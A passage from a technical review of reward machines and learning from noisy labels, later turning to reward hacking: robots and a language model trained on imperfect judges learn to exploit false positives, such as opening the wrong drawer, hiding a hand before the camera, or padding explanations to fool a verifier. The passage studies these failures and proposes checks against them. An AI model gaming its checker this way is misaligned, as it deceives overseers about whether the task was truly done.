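If the agent labelled its experience using a belief that changed at every step, the same walk could produce different traces in different episodes. The agent therefore keeps two copies of its belief. A frozen copy supplies the labels, again with a cut-off of 0.5, and the agent updates the other with every report. If the two differ by more than a threshold at the end of an episode, the updated belief replaces the frozen one. The agent then discards its policy, inferred machine and stored traces, which all depend on the old labels, and starts learning again.

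A wrong map can leave the agent with rewards that no reward machine can account for. Suppose the task is to take coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle, and the map shows one obstacle that isn't there. A route through the false obstacle earns 1 and a route through a real one earns 0, but both can produce the same trace of labels, and a reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same trace. Some errors do no harm. If either coffee or water will do, the agent can mistake water for coffee and still learn the task.

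Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if the most likely map eventually becomes correct and stays so, and if episodes are long enough. The required length is 2^(|S|+1) × (|U|+1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of cells and |U| the number of machine states. For their 108-cell office grid, that is more than 10³³ steps. The agent still learned with episodes of at most 2,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't explain the result.

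The experiments also included 75 house floor plans, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. Median training time was between 40,000 and 49,000 steps, depending on the detector. Without belief updates it was about 190,000 steps, excluding 12 floor plans on which inferring the machine took too long. The map settled after only about 500 steps, so the detector's quality hardly affected total training time.

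On the office grid, even a detector that was always wrong worked as well as a perfect one, because the agent knew it was always wrong. The simulated reports followed exactly the error rates the agent assumed. In a real building, the error rates may differ from those assumed. If a brass door handle triggers the key detector almost every time, repeated reports will convince the agent that a key is there, much as near-identical images of the closed gripper distorted the structured belief. Verginis and colleagues leave mismatched error rates to future work.

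### Maps of objects instead of cells

Most of these methods need a list of all the states, which an agent with only camera images does not have. The list also grows quickly. Ding and colleagues' small surveillance example has 15 pairs of place and label set and 52 automaton states, so the linear programme covers 780 combined states. Taheri and Aksaray shorten the list by leaving the label sets out of the state. On 400 cells with three uncertain propositions, their method computes a plan in 0.83 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the updated version of the earlier planner. Their method still takes 28 seconds per plan on 2,500 cells for a task with three places to visit in order.

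Robots often store a semantic map instead, which records each object's probable position and type. In *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*, Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015) have the designer choose a confidence level δ, then find the shortest path that satisfies the formula with at least that probability. This turns planning under uncertainty into an ordinary shortest-path problem. In the two-room example, a five-step path to A is enough for δ = 0.6, but δ = 0.95 requires a 15-step path through both rooms.

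*Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) updates the map as the robot moves. It builds plans from random samples, without first dividing the space into cells. Its propositions include a probability threshold that the designer sets. Taheri and Aksaray object that such thresholds discard information. With a threshold of 0.5, a room that has the key with probability 0.6 counts the same as one with probability 0.99.

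*Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) also writes the specification in terms of the robot's belief. If the belief is too uncertain to satisfy the formula, the planner adds actions that improve the belief. This lets the designer require the robot to look without setting a separate risk threshold.

*Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (Salanova, Morilla and colleagues, 2026) combines the search for objects with the mission. In one example, the robot must spend time at the washing machine, then at the bed, and never go near the sofa. A VLM identifies objects and rooms in the camera images, and the task automaton determines which of them matter next. The planner chooses between three kinds of destination: an object that would advance the task, a place where an object not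 yet found is likely to be, and the edge of the explored area. For instance, if the robot sees a microwave, the area around it is a good place to look for a fridge. The planner also penalises steps that could leave the robot stuck if a later object turns out to be missing.

In photorealistic indoor simulations with five types of mission, this method completed more missions than the alternatives, with shorter paths and less exploration. It handles detector errors more simply than a Bayesian update does. When the robot sees the same object several times, the map keeps the highest confidence, so low-confidence detections cannot correct an overconfident one, however many there are.

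Knowing when to stop looking is harder if the robot doesn't know how many objects there are. *When to Make a Decision* (2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, gives the example of collecting all the mugs in a room. In the two-room example, finding A empty proves that the key is in B, but a robot that has found three mugs can't rule out a fourth.

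## Learning the task automaton from mislabelled traces

Sometimes nobody has written the reward machine. A person may be able to tell whether a robot did a job properly without being able to list the conditions. The agent then has to infer the machine from its own episodes, by looking for an automaton that explains how each episode ended given the label sets its detectors produced. If some labels are wrong, the agent can't reliably check the machine against them, and it has no correct machine that would reveal the errors.

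### How one false label produces a wrong machine

An exact learner searches for the smallest machine that gives the right ending for every trace so far. Suppose the task is the running example, where *key*, *door* and *lava* each mean that the agent is in a cell of that kind. Earlier episodes, all correctly labelled, have shown that going to the door without the key achieves nothing and that touching lava at the start ends the task in failure. The agent now completes the task in four steps, but the detector falsely reports lava at step 3.

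| Step | What happens | Reported labels | State in the correct machine | State in the learned machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks towards the key | { } | start | start |
| 2 | reaches the key | {key} | has key | has key |
| 3 | walks past the lava | {lava} | failed | has key |
| 4 | reaches the door and succeeds | {door} | failed | done |

The correct machine ends in *failed* on these labels, so the exact learner has to reject it. The smallest machine that fits has no transition from *has key* to *failed*, so it bans lava only until the agent has the key. An agent trained on this machine's rewards might well cross the lava on the way to the door.

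More data can make the problem worse. Suppose that in a later episode the agent reaches the key, takes one more step and then actually touches lava. The exact learner can fit both traces by adding a state for the extra step, so that lava is harmless immediately after the key and fatal one step later. If the agent instead touches lava immediately after reaching the key, both traces begin with { }, {key}, {lava}, but one episode has already failed while the other goes on to succeed, so no machine fits both.

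Verginis and colleagues keep an exact learner and try to correct the labels, starting again whenever their map of the environment changes enough. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), Parać, Nodari and colleagues point out that this doesn't work if the layout changes between episodes. Their method, Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines), lets the learner leave some traces unexplained. Parać and colleagues extended it in their October 2026 paper.

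### From detections to weighted examples

Prob-IRM first uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each detection is real, as Ghasemi and colleagues' planner does. On the office grid, this probability is 0.65 for the 99 per cent coffee sensor described earlier. A 90 per cent sensor would correctly detect coffee in 1.67 per cent of cells on average and falsely detect it in 9.81 per cent. The probability would then be 1.67 / (1.67 + 9.81) ≈ 0.15, so about six in seven detections would be false.

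The noise levels in the Prob-IRM experiments are values of this posterior probability, so they make the sensors seem less accurate than they are. On such a grid, a sensor must be right about 99.5 per cent of the time to give a posterior of 0.8, with about one false coffee detection every 210 steps.

The calculation gives a probability for every proposition at every step. ILASP, the program that learns the machine, needs definite labels, so Prob-IRM samples ten traces from each episode, drawing each label according to its probability. If the lava detection in the four-step episode has a posterior of 0.65, about six or seven of the ten traces will contain the false lava label and the rest will be correct. Keeping only the most likely trace would have lost the correct version. Prob-IRM then deletes empty label sets and merges repeated ones.

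Each distinct trace becomes one example, with a penalty for leaving it unexplained:

penalty = w × (k + 0.25m)

Here k is how often the trace came up in sampling, and m is how often Prob-IRM generated it from the current machine. The weight w is 1 divided by the number of examples with the same ending. An untrained agent fails far more often than it succeeds, so without w, the first machine for an office task encoded only the ban on stepping on decorations. The term with m keeps valid but rare routes in the data after the trained agent has settled on one route.

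### Trading size against unexplained traces

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) learns logical rules from examples, and a reward machine can be written as such rules. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, gave it a way to ignore examples at a cost. It looks for the hypothesis H with the lowest score:

score(H) = length(H) + total penalty of the examples that H does not explain

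ILASP must explain any example with an infinite penalty. With finite penalties, it still guarantees the lowest possible score, which many similar systems do not.

Suppose the wrong machine in the table has length L, and adding the missing lava transition would increase this by 4. The traces with the false lava have a total penalty of 5. Traces from other episodes, in which the agent really touched lava after getting the key, have a total penalty of 30. The wrong machine scores L + 30 and the correct one scores L + 4 + 5 = L + 9, so ILASP picks the correct one because its score is lower. If real contacts were so rare that their penalties totalled only 3, the wrong machine would score L + 3 and ILASP would pick it instead.

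In two tests on artificial data, Law and colleagues found that ILASP stayed well over 90 per cent accurate with 20 per cent of the examples mislabelled. One task was to learn what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that some loop visits every node exactly once. The graphs were described correctly, but some were wrongly labelled as Hamiltonian or non-Hamiltonian. In Prob-IRM, by contrast, the outcome of each episode is known but the description of the episode may be wrong, and a longer episode has more places for an error.

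### When to learn a new machine

An exact learner starts again whenever a trace contradicts its machine. Prob-IRM can't distinguish a contradiction from a false label, so it compares its final belief about the task state with the known ending. If the agent succeeded and the belief in *done* is q, the error is −ln q, which is 0.11 for q = 0.9 and 1.61 for q = 0.2. When the average error since the last update exceeds 0.6, ILASP searches for a new machine. This threshold corresponds to giving the true endings a typical probability of about 55 per cent. Prob-IRM adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one, and the policy is then learned from scratch.

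Rewards also depend on the belief, as in Parac and Ardon's method, with 1 for *done* and −1 for *failed*. Prob-IRM adds a shaping reward for progress. Each task state u has a potential Φ(u), which is the number of states minus the number of transitions on the shortest path to *done*. The shaping reward is γΦ̄′ − Φ̄, where Φ̄ and Φ̄′ are the average potentials under the old and new beliefs.

In a four-state machine where the key always comes before the door, Φ is 2 in *start* and 3 in *has key*. If the belief in *has key* rises from 0 to 0.65, the average potential rises from 2 to 2.65. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 × 2.65 − 2 ≈ 0.62. With the original machine for the running example, the agent would receive nothing for the key, because a direct transition from *start* to *done*, included in case both events happen at once, makes *start* and *has key* equally close to the end. The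 coffee machine that Parac and colleagues use as an illustration has the same flaw.

### What the learned machines achieved

The 2026 experiments used the office grid, with random layouts, and WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball among twelve moving coloured balls and has to touch certain colours. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where two sensors were noisy. The posterior was 1, 0.9 or 0.8.

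The table compares Prob-IRM with ISA, the exact learner it builds on, and with recurrent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a memory network instead of a reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | fails |
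| Places A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | slower, but succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | succeeds at all noise levels | fails even without noise | no progress |

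Agents with a correct handcrafted machine did about as well as Prob-IRM on most tasks, though they usually learned faster because they didn't have to infer a machine. ISA failed on the last task because the set-up gave it all the conflicting traces at once and it ran out of time, not because of noise.

In a further test on the coffee task, all the relevant sensors were noisy, and Prob-IRM outperformed the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine can go straight from *start* to *done* if coffee and office occur together. When both sensors are noisy, every step therefore moves a little belief to *done*, and the episode stops once the belief in the final states reaches one half. This belief built up more slowly in the learned machine.

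Parac and colleagues also tried hard labels in place of beliefs, with all sensors at 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 for counting an event as real worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection and made learning impossible. ISA also used hard labels and failed with less noise, so the success at 0.7 suggests that ILASP's ability to ignore examples matters more than the beliefs do on this simple task.

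Two other tests were harder. In the first, the sensors were classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, with average F1 scores from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached the best possible performance, though Prob-IRM was only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine. In the second, the agent had to visit places in sequence with sensors at 0.8. Performance was high for up to three places, lower for four and very poor for five. If sampling keeps each real event with probability 0.8, a correct trace keeps all its events 51 per cent of the time for three places but 33 per cent for five, before counting false detections.

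ILASP took less than 1 per cent of the training time on both coffee tasks. On the task with places A to D, its average share of the training time rose from 0.2 per cent with perfect sensors to 27 per cent with sensors at 0.8, and it reached 75 per cent in the worst run.

The 2024 version stored its policy in a table and rounded the beliefs to look them up, which restricted it to grids. Its agents relearned the machine more often as noise increased, and lost their policy each time. The 2026 version uses a neural network, collects many more episodes before each decision to relearn, and adds examples from the current machine. With these changes, it had to learn the machine only once on the coffee task. But the newer tests did not go below a posterior of 0.8. In 2024, Parać and colleagues also tried 0.5, and with all sensors noisy, training did not finish within 24 hours. They put the practical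 lower limit at about 0.75.

### What can still go wrong

Prob-IRM can leave out a condition that the environment always enforces. Suppose *door* again means "the door is open" and the door opens only with the key. Every trace with an open door ends in success, so the shortest machine checks only *door*. That machine classifies every possible trace in this environment correctly, but it gives the agent no reward for fetching the key, and it would be wrong in a building where someone had left the door open.

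Finite penalties also remove ISA's guarantee of eventually finding a correct machine. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the agent can complete the task by visiting either A or B. The penalties for ignoring traces add up to 10, and adding a transition to the machine carries a penalty of 6. After one episode of each kind, each trace has a penalty of 5, so ILASP ignores one trace rather than adding a transition for it. As the balance of episodes shifts, ILASP can switch back and forth between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Each switch takes more episodes than the last, and the hundredth takes about 500 million, so endless switching is unlikely in practice.

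The same trade-off affects ordinary training. The default total penalty is 3,200, so a transition with a penalty of 4 is worth adding once it explains traces that account for 1/800 of that total. A lower total keeps out more noise, but it also keeps out more valid routes that are rare. With totals of 100 and 200, the machines were too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably.

The method also relies on knowing for certain how each episode ended, which Parac and colleagues consider reasonable if a person supervises the agent. If a vision-language model judged success instead, some examples would record the wrong ending as well as the wrong labels. Like IBU, the belief update counts repeated readings from the same place as new evidence.

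### Noisy rewards and hidden rooms

Noise is easier to handle when it affects only the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a method, first published in 2022, for tasks with correct labels but varying rewards. In its mining task, the agent has to find equipment, dig up ore and take it to a market where prices vary, so the same trace may earn 0.95 one time and 1 another. JIRP, an exact learner, built larger and larger reward machines to fit these differences until it ran out of time.

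A stochastic reward machine gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards. The learner is given a bound ε on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward is within ε of the mean for its transition. When a trace contains a reward outside this range, the learner first tries to adjust the means. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all such traces, then re-estimates the means from all the consistent traces so far.

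Corazza and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the noise does not hide real differences between rewards. The condition fails, for example, if one transition gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives rewards between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a single mean of 0.5 fits both, although their true means are 0.15 and 0.5. In the mining task, the method learned faster than one that replayed each surprising trace 20 times and averaged the rewards. In a farming task, the replay method got stuck because the same sequence of events rarely occurred twice.

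A similar tolerance wouldn't work for labels, because even a small detector error can produce a false *lava* label and move the machine to *failed*, whereas a reward of 0.95 is still close to 1.

Partial observability is a different problem again. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, study agents that see only the room they are in but label it correctly. In the cookie task described earlier, a one-state machine can reproduce every reward by paying 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. It is useless as a memory, because it doesn't record where the cookie might be. They therefore look for the machine that best predicts the next label set, by minimising

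Σ log |N(u, σ)|

over all steps in the data, where N(u, σ) is the set of label sets that have ever followed σ in task state u. The best machine for the cookie task has four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room and cookie in the blue room. Agents that learned a machine this way reached an optimal policy, while agents with recurrent networks made little progress.

False labels would be especially harmful here, because a label set that occurred once counts the same in N as one that occurred a thousand times. If two label sets can follow a given pair (u, σ), 1,000 visits to that pair add 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 to the objective the learner minimises. A single false label adds a third possibility and raises this to 1,000 × ln 3 ≈ 1,099, so the learner may add a state to isolate the error. The agent also looks for a new machine whenever it sees a label set outside N,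 so a noisy detector could trigger this search repeatedly. Toro Icarte and colleagues list noise in the detectors among the problems they do not know how to handle.

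## How training pushes a policy towards a detector's false positives

So far, wrong labels have mostly occurred by chance. Training can also make them more frequent, because the policy determines which states the detector labels, and those labels determine how the policy changes.

The earlier detector for *key* is 99 per cent accurate on its test set but mistakes a gripper pressing the key against the table for one holding it. An untrained robot manages to grasp the key in only one attempt out of five, but pressing down on it is easy. If the label *key* earns a reward of 1, trying to grasp the key earns 0.2 on average and pressing it earns 1. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely, so the robot will press more and more often. Eventually, the detector may be wrong about most of what the robot does. Pressing the key is a perfect solution to the surrogate task that Li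 and colleagues define, in which L̂ supplies the rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can exploit a false positive only if it can reach the states that trigger it. The robot here can reach those states, because if it can reach for the key, it can also press on it.

### A hand between the camera and the object

The best-known case involved human judges. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people repeatedly compare two short clips of an agent and choose the one closer to the goal. They then trained the agent with a reward model fitted to these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, note that the judges had only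 one viewpoint.

The evaluators judged new clips throughout training, so fresh labels alone do not prevent the problem. The labels must also be correct, and the evaluators could not tell from that camera angle whether the hand was touching the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a vision-language model is the judge. A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it is already partly open. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the robot doesn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper one more than 20 mm further out. The simulator's record of the drawer positions determines the outcome, and the reward models have no access to it.

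The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that produces each short series of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 episodes per run. As the reward, they used the probability of success that Robometer, one of the judges described earlier, estimated from the instruction and eight frames. They repeated the training with other rewards, including a true reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened.

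| Reward used in training | Runs | Success, change in points | Wrong-object failures, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, in its developers' own recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

During training, the success rate rose from 17 to 27 per cent, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14 to 25 per cent. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this. With the true reward, success rose at least as much, and the change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The increase in these failures therefore came from the reward, not from the task or the learning algorithm.

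The developers' recipe ends an episode once Robometer's estimate of the probability of success passes 0.6, which turns Robometer into a yes-or-no detector. On attempts from a related experiment, this detector accepted 73 per cent of successes, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures and less than 2 per cent of other failures.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the true reward. The failure rates after training on the two rewards differed by 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25.

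### Why the accuracy figure hid the problem

Robometer looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts. Its AUROC was 0.850, so a random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was only 0.539, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average over all 424 failures, and only 72 of them involved the wrong drawer. For the other 352, in which the robot mostly achieved very little, the AUROC was 0.914:

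(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 ≈ 0.850

If the two component figures stayed the same, the trained policy's mix of failures would lower the overall AUROC to about 0.79, without any change in Robometer.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every outcome, so Robometer uses the instruction. With "open the top drawer", the average score for successful openings of the middle drawer should have fallen, but it rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from other tasks, but doesn't distinguish one drawer from another.

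Accuracy on held-out data is still useful. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a version's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. The drawer results are consistent with this, since success rose under Robometer. But an average over all failures can't show which kind will become more common as success rises.

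### Which outcomes become more common

A simple formula predicts the drawer result fairly well. A common way to train a policy is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the initial policy and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from it. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. If p₀ is the initial probability of an outcome and r is its reward, the best policy under this objective produces the outcome with probability

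p(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) × exp(r / β)

The table applies this rule to the drawer task with β = 0.5, using the same score for every attempt in a class. The scores for successes and wrong-object failures are the averages that Luo and colleagues report. The 0.18 for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
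| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 2.08, gives the last column. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common because both score well above the average. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they outscore the attempts they replace. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts.

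Luo and colleagues saw this replacement in a second study, which used a different starting policy and drawer layout. They compared each test episode before and after training on Robometer. Over five runs, 302 episodes that had failed without a wrong-object failure became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

The rule only approximates this kind of training, because the main runs limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from π₀, and because training can produce movements that the initial policy never made. Luo and colleagues also applied the rule to individual episodes, choosing β to match the reward that training had gained. The rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs.

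With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If every attempt in a class received the constant score in the table, wrong-object failures would peak at about 37 per cent near β = 0.11 and then decline, since successes score slightly higher. But real scores vary within each class, and in the second study 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. In a related experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for a frozen policy, and in two runs it settled on the highest-scoring ones. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 test episodes. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, a drop that an engineer would have noticed.

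Stopping training early does not avoid the problem. In the second study, successes and wrong-object failures both increased at every checkpoint, so a shorter run would have produced fewer of each.

### Predictions made before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions in advance. In their task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by position, not colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the target, so the relevant comparison is between their scores.

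When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. With the decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong-object stacks. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73, so the rule predicted no increase. In a third set-up, the decoy was in the second position but was blue in half of the episodes. The rule again predicted no increase, because Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores and the policy chose positions in mostly the same way for both decoy colours.

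| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | near-red | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | near-red | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | near-red or blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
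3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check's prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made it before training. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by hand if there is no simulator. Its weakness is step 2, which requires someone to think of the relevant kind of failure first. An engineer who had not thought of wrong drawers would have grouped them with the other failures and seen only the reassuring overall average.

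Researchers can also audit a checker before they train a policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program is a list of formal rules over 124,416 possible situations, so they could compute exactly which facts mattered. One of their imperfect checkers tested whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, but ignored any irrelevant facts cited with them. On pairs of test explanations written for the audit, it scored the worse one higher 21 per cent of the time, and its scores were too high on average.

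During training, the model learned to exploit this weakness by padding its explanations to about eight facts each, in one case where only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. Training on the checker's score did some damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied too much to predict from the audit.

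### Putting the other drawers back

Wrong-object failures score well because the robot has visibly moved something. Luo and colleagues removed that evidence by returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the simulator after each attempt. They then rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same Robometer. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

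With this reward, drawer successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly as with the true reward. In the stacking set-up that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent, with no wrong-object stacks. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8 per cent of trials with the repaired reward and 24.2 per cent with the original, while success rates were about the same.

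In one control experiment, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. A second set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no labels, but training has to take place in a simulator, because nobody can put a real drawer back after an attempt and film the same attempt again. The repair also removes only errors that come from objects the instruction doesn't name, so it would not help with the robot that presses on the key, which is the object the instruction names.

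An engineer with labelled attempts can instead train a classifier on them. In the second study, Luo and colleagues replaced Robometer with a small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts, some from policies that had trained on learned rewards. The classifier gave wrong-object failures a below-average score, and training a policy on it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing those failures.

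### Rewriting the question

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. They used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to judge whether a simulated robot had completed a task called Assemble-Nut. The reward from the model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labelled the task complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. Li and colleagues' DrawerWorld baseline, described earlier, failed in the same way.

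Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the instruction it receives. It needs between three and ten demonstrations, with a person marking when each one succeeds. Every demonstration is cut off at each of its time steps, so a single recording provides many clips of unfinished work. A second model then receives the current instruction with examples of wrong verdicts and proposes a new wording. The method keeps the new wording if it improves

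share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

and tries this 100 times. The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. But a judge that always answers "no" already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds such a wording. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run it ten times and keep the best result.

On a task of moving a can into a bin, the new wording reduced the judge's false positives from 26.1 per cent to zero, but the judge then accepted only 68.8 per cent of successes instead of all of them. This can be a good trade, because missed successes slow learning but do not reward the wrong behaviour as false positives do. To see the effect under the reweighting rule, suppose an untrained robot places the can in 2 per cent of attempts and only lifts it in 30 per cent, and take β = 0.25. If the judge gives both outcomes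 a reward of 1, training raises correct placements to 6 per cent and mere lifting to 90 per cent. If the judge rejects every lift and accepts 68.8 per cent of placements, correct placements rise to about 44 per cent.

Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better on most simulated tasks, by up to 40 per cent. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, they matched policies trained on true rewards. Some wordings were odd. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the model perceived the scene.

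The false-positive rate may be higher than zero during training, because a policy could find kinds of false positive that no expert would demonstrate. The zero was measured on the same demonstrations that the method used to choose the wording. These were all competent attempts at the right task, and they contain unfinished work but no wrong objects or hands blocking the camera.

### What a formal specification changes

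The reward for an episode depends only on the trace. If the reward machine is correct, a robot that skips a step or does things in the wrong order can therefore earn an undeserved reward only if the labelling function gets at least one label wrong.

A reward machine makes an exploited detector error easier to find because it records the steps at which it changed state. A judge of the whole task gives one score for an entire video, so an engineer who doubts the score has to watch all of it. In a successful episode of the running example, the machine usually changes state twice, first to *has key* and then to *done*. If the robot earned the reward without getting the key or opening the door, at least one of the labels that triggered those changes was false, and a few frames around each step should show which. For *lava*, the policy gains from false negatives, which don't change the machine's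 state, so an engineer would also have to check a sample of ordinary steps.

Luo and colleagues' check also works on one proposition at a time. Suppose the untrained robot grasps the key in 20 per cent of attempts, presses on it in 5 per cent and does neither in the rest. If the detector returns 1 for both grasping and pressing, and 0 otherwise, the average reward for the label *key* is 0.25. Pressing earns 1, which is more than the average, so training will make it more common.

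Whether the false label matters depends on which steps the reward machine rewards. If it rewards only opening the door, and the door is really locked, a robot that presses on the key gains nothing, because it still can't open the door. If the machine also gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, as GPT-4o's DoorKey machine does, the robot gains from the false label even if it never opens the door. Intermediate rewards speed up learning, but each one gives the policy another detector to exploit.

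Writing the task formally does not improve the detectors. The drawer task, "eventually the middle drawer is open", has only one proposition, and a model that can't tell which drawer the instruction means will misjudge that proposition in any formula. Adding "never move the upper drawer" would help only if the detector for that movement were reliable and "move" were sensibly defined. If any movement over 1 mm counted, nearly every successful attempt would probably have violated the rule.

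The robot experiments all used a reward for a whole task, so we can only infer that their results apply to the separate propositions of a reward machine. One experiment in *Robometer* (2026) comes close to testing this inference. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues divided a real robot's task into two stages and used a reward model to determine when to move on, much as a label advances a reward machine. With Robometer as the reward model, the success rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent. With RoboReward, which often gave the top score for handling the wrong object in a simpler task, it stayed at 20 per cent. They attribute the lack of improvement to inaccurate rewards and unreliable changes of stage.

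Language models provide evidence on separate yes-or-no judgements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged to be met. Before training, 10.3 per cent of its judgements were false positives, according to the majority vote of three stronger models. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged to be newly met since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a better judge, which had 4.8 per cent false positives before training, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

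About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that contained only one of the two things the criterion required. A formal specification can avoid this by making each requirement a separate proposition and joining them with "and" in the formula.

A better judge did not correct for anything the criteria left out. Even after training with the better judge, strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the original model's when they compared them without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and concise. A specification with no proposition for lava has the same kind of gap, however good its other detectors are.

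## Errors by chance, by attack and by the agent's own interference

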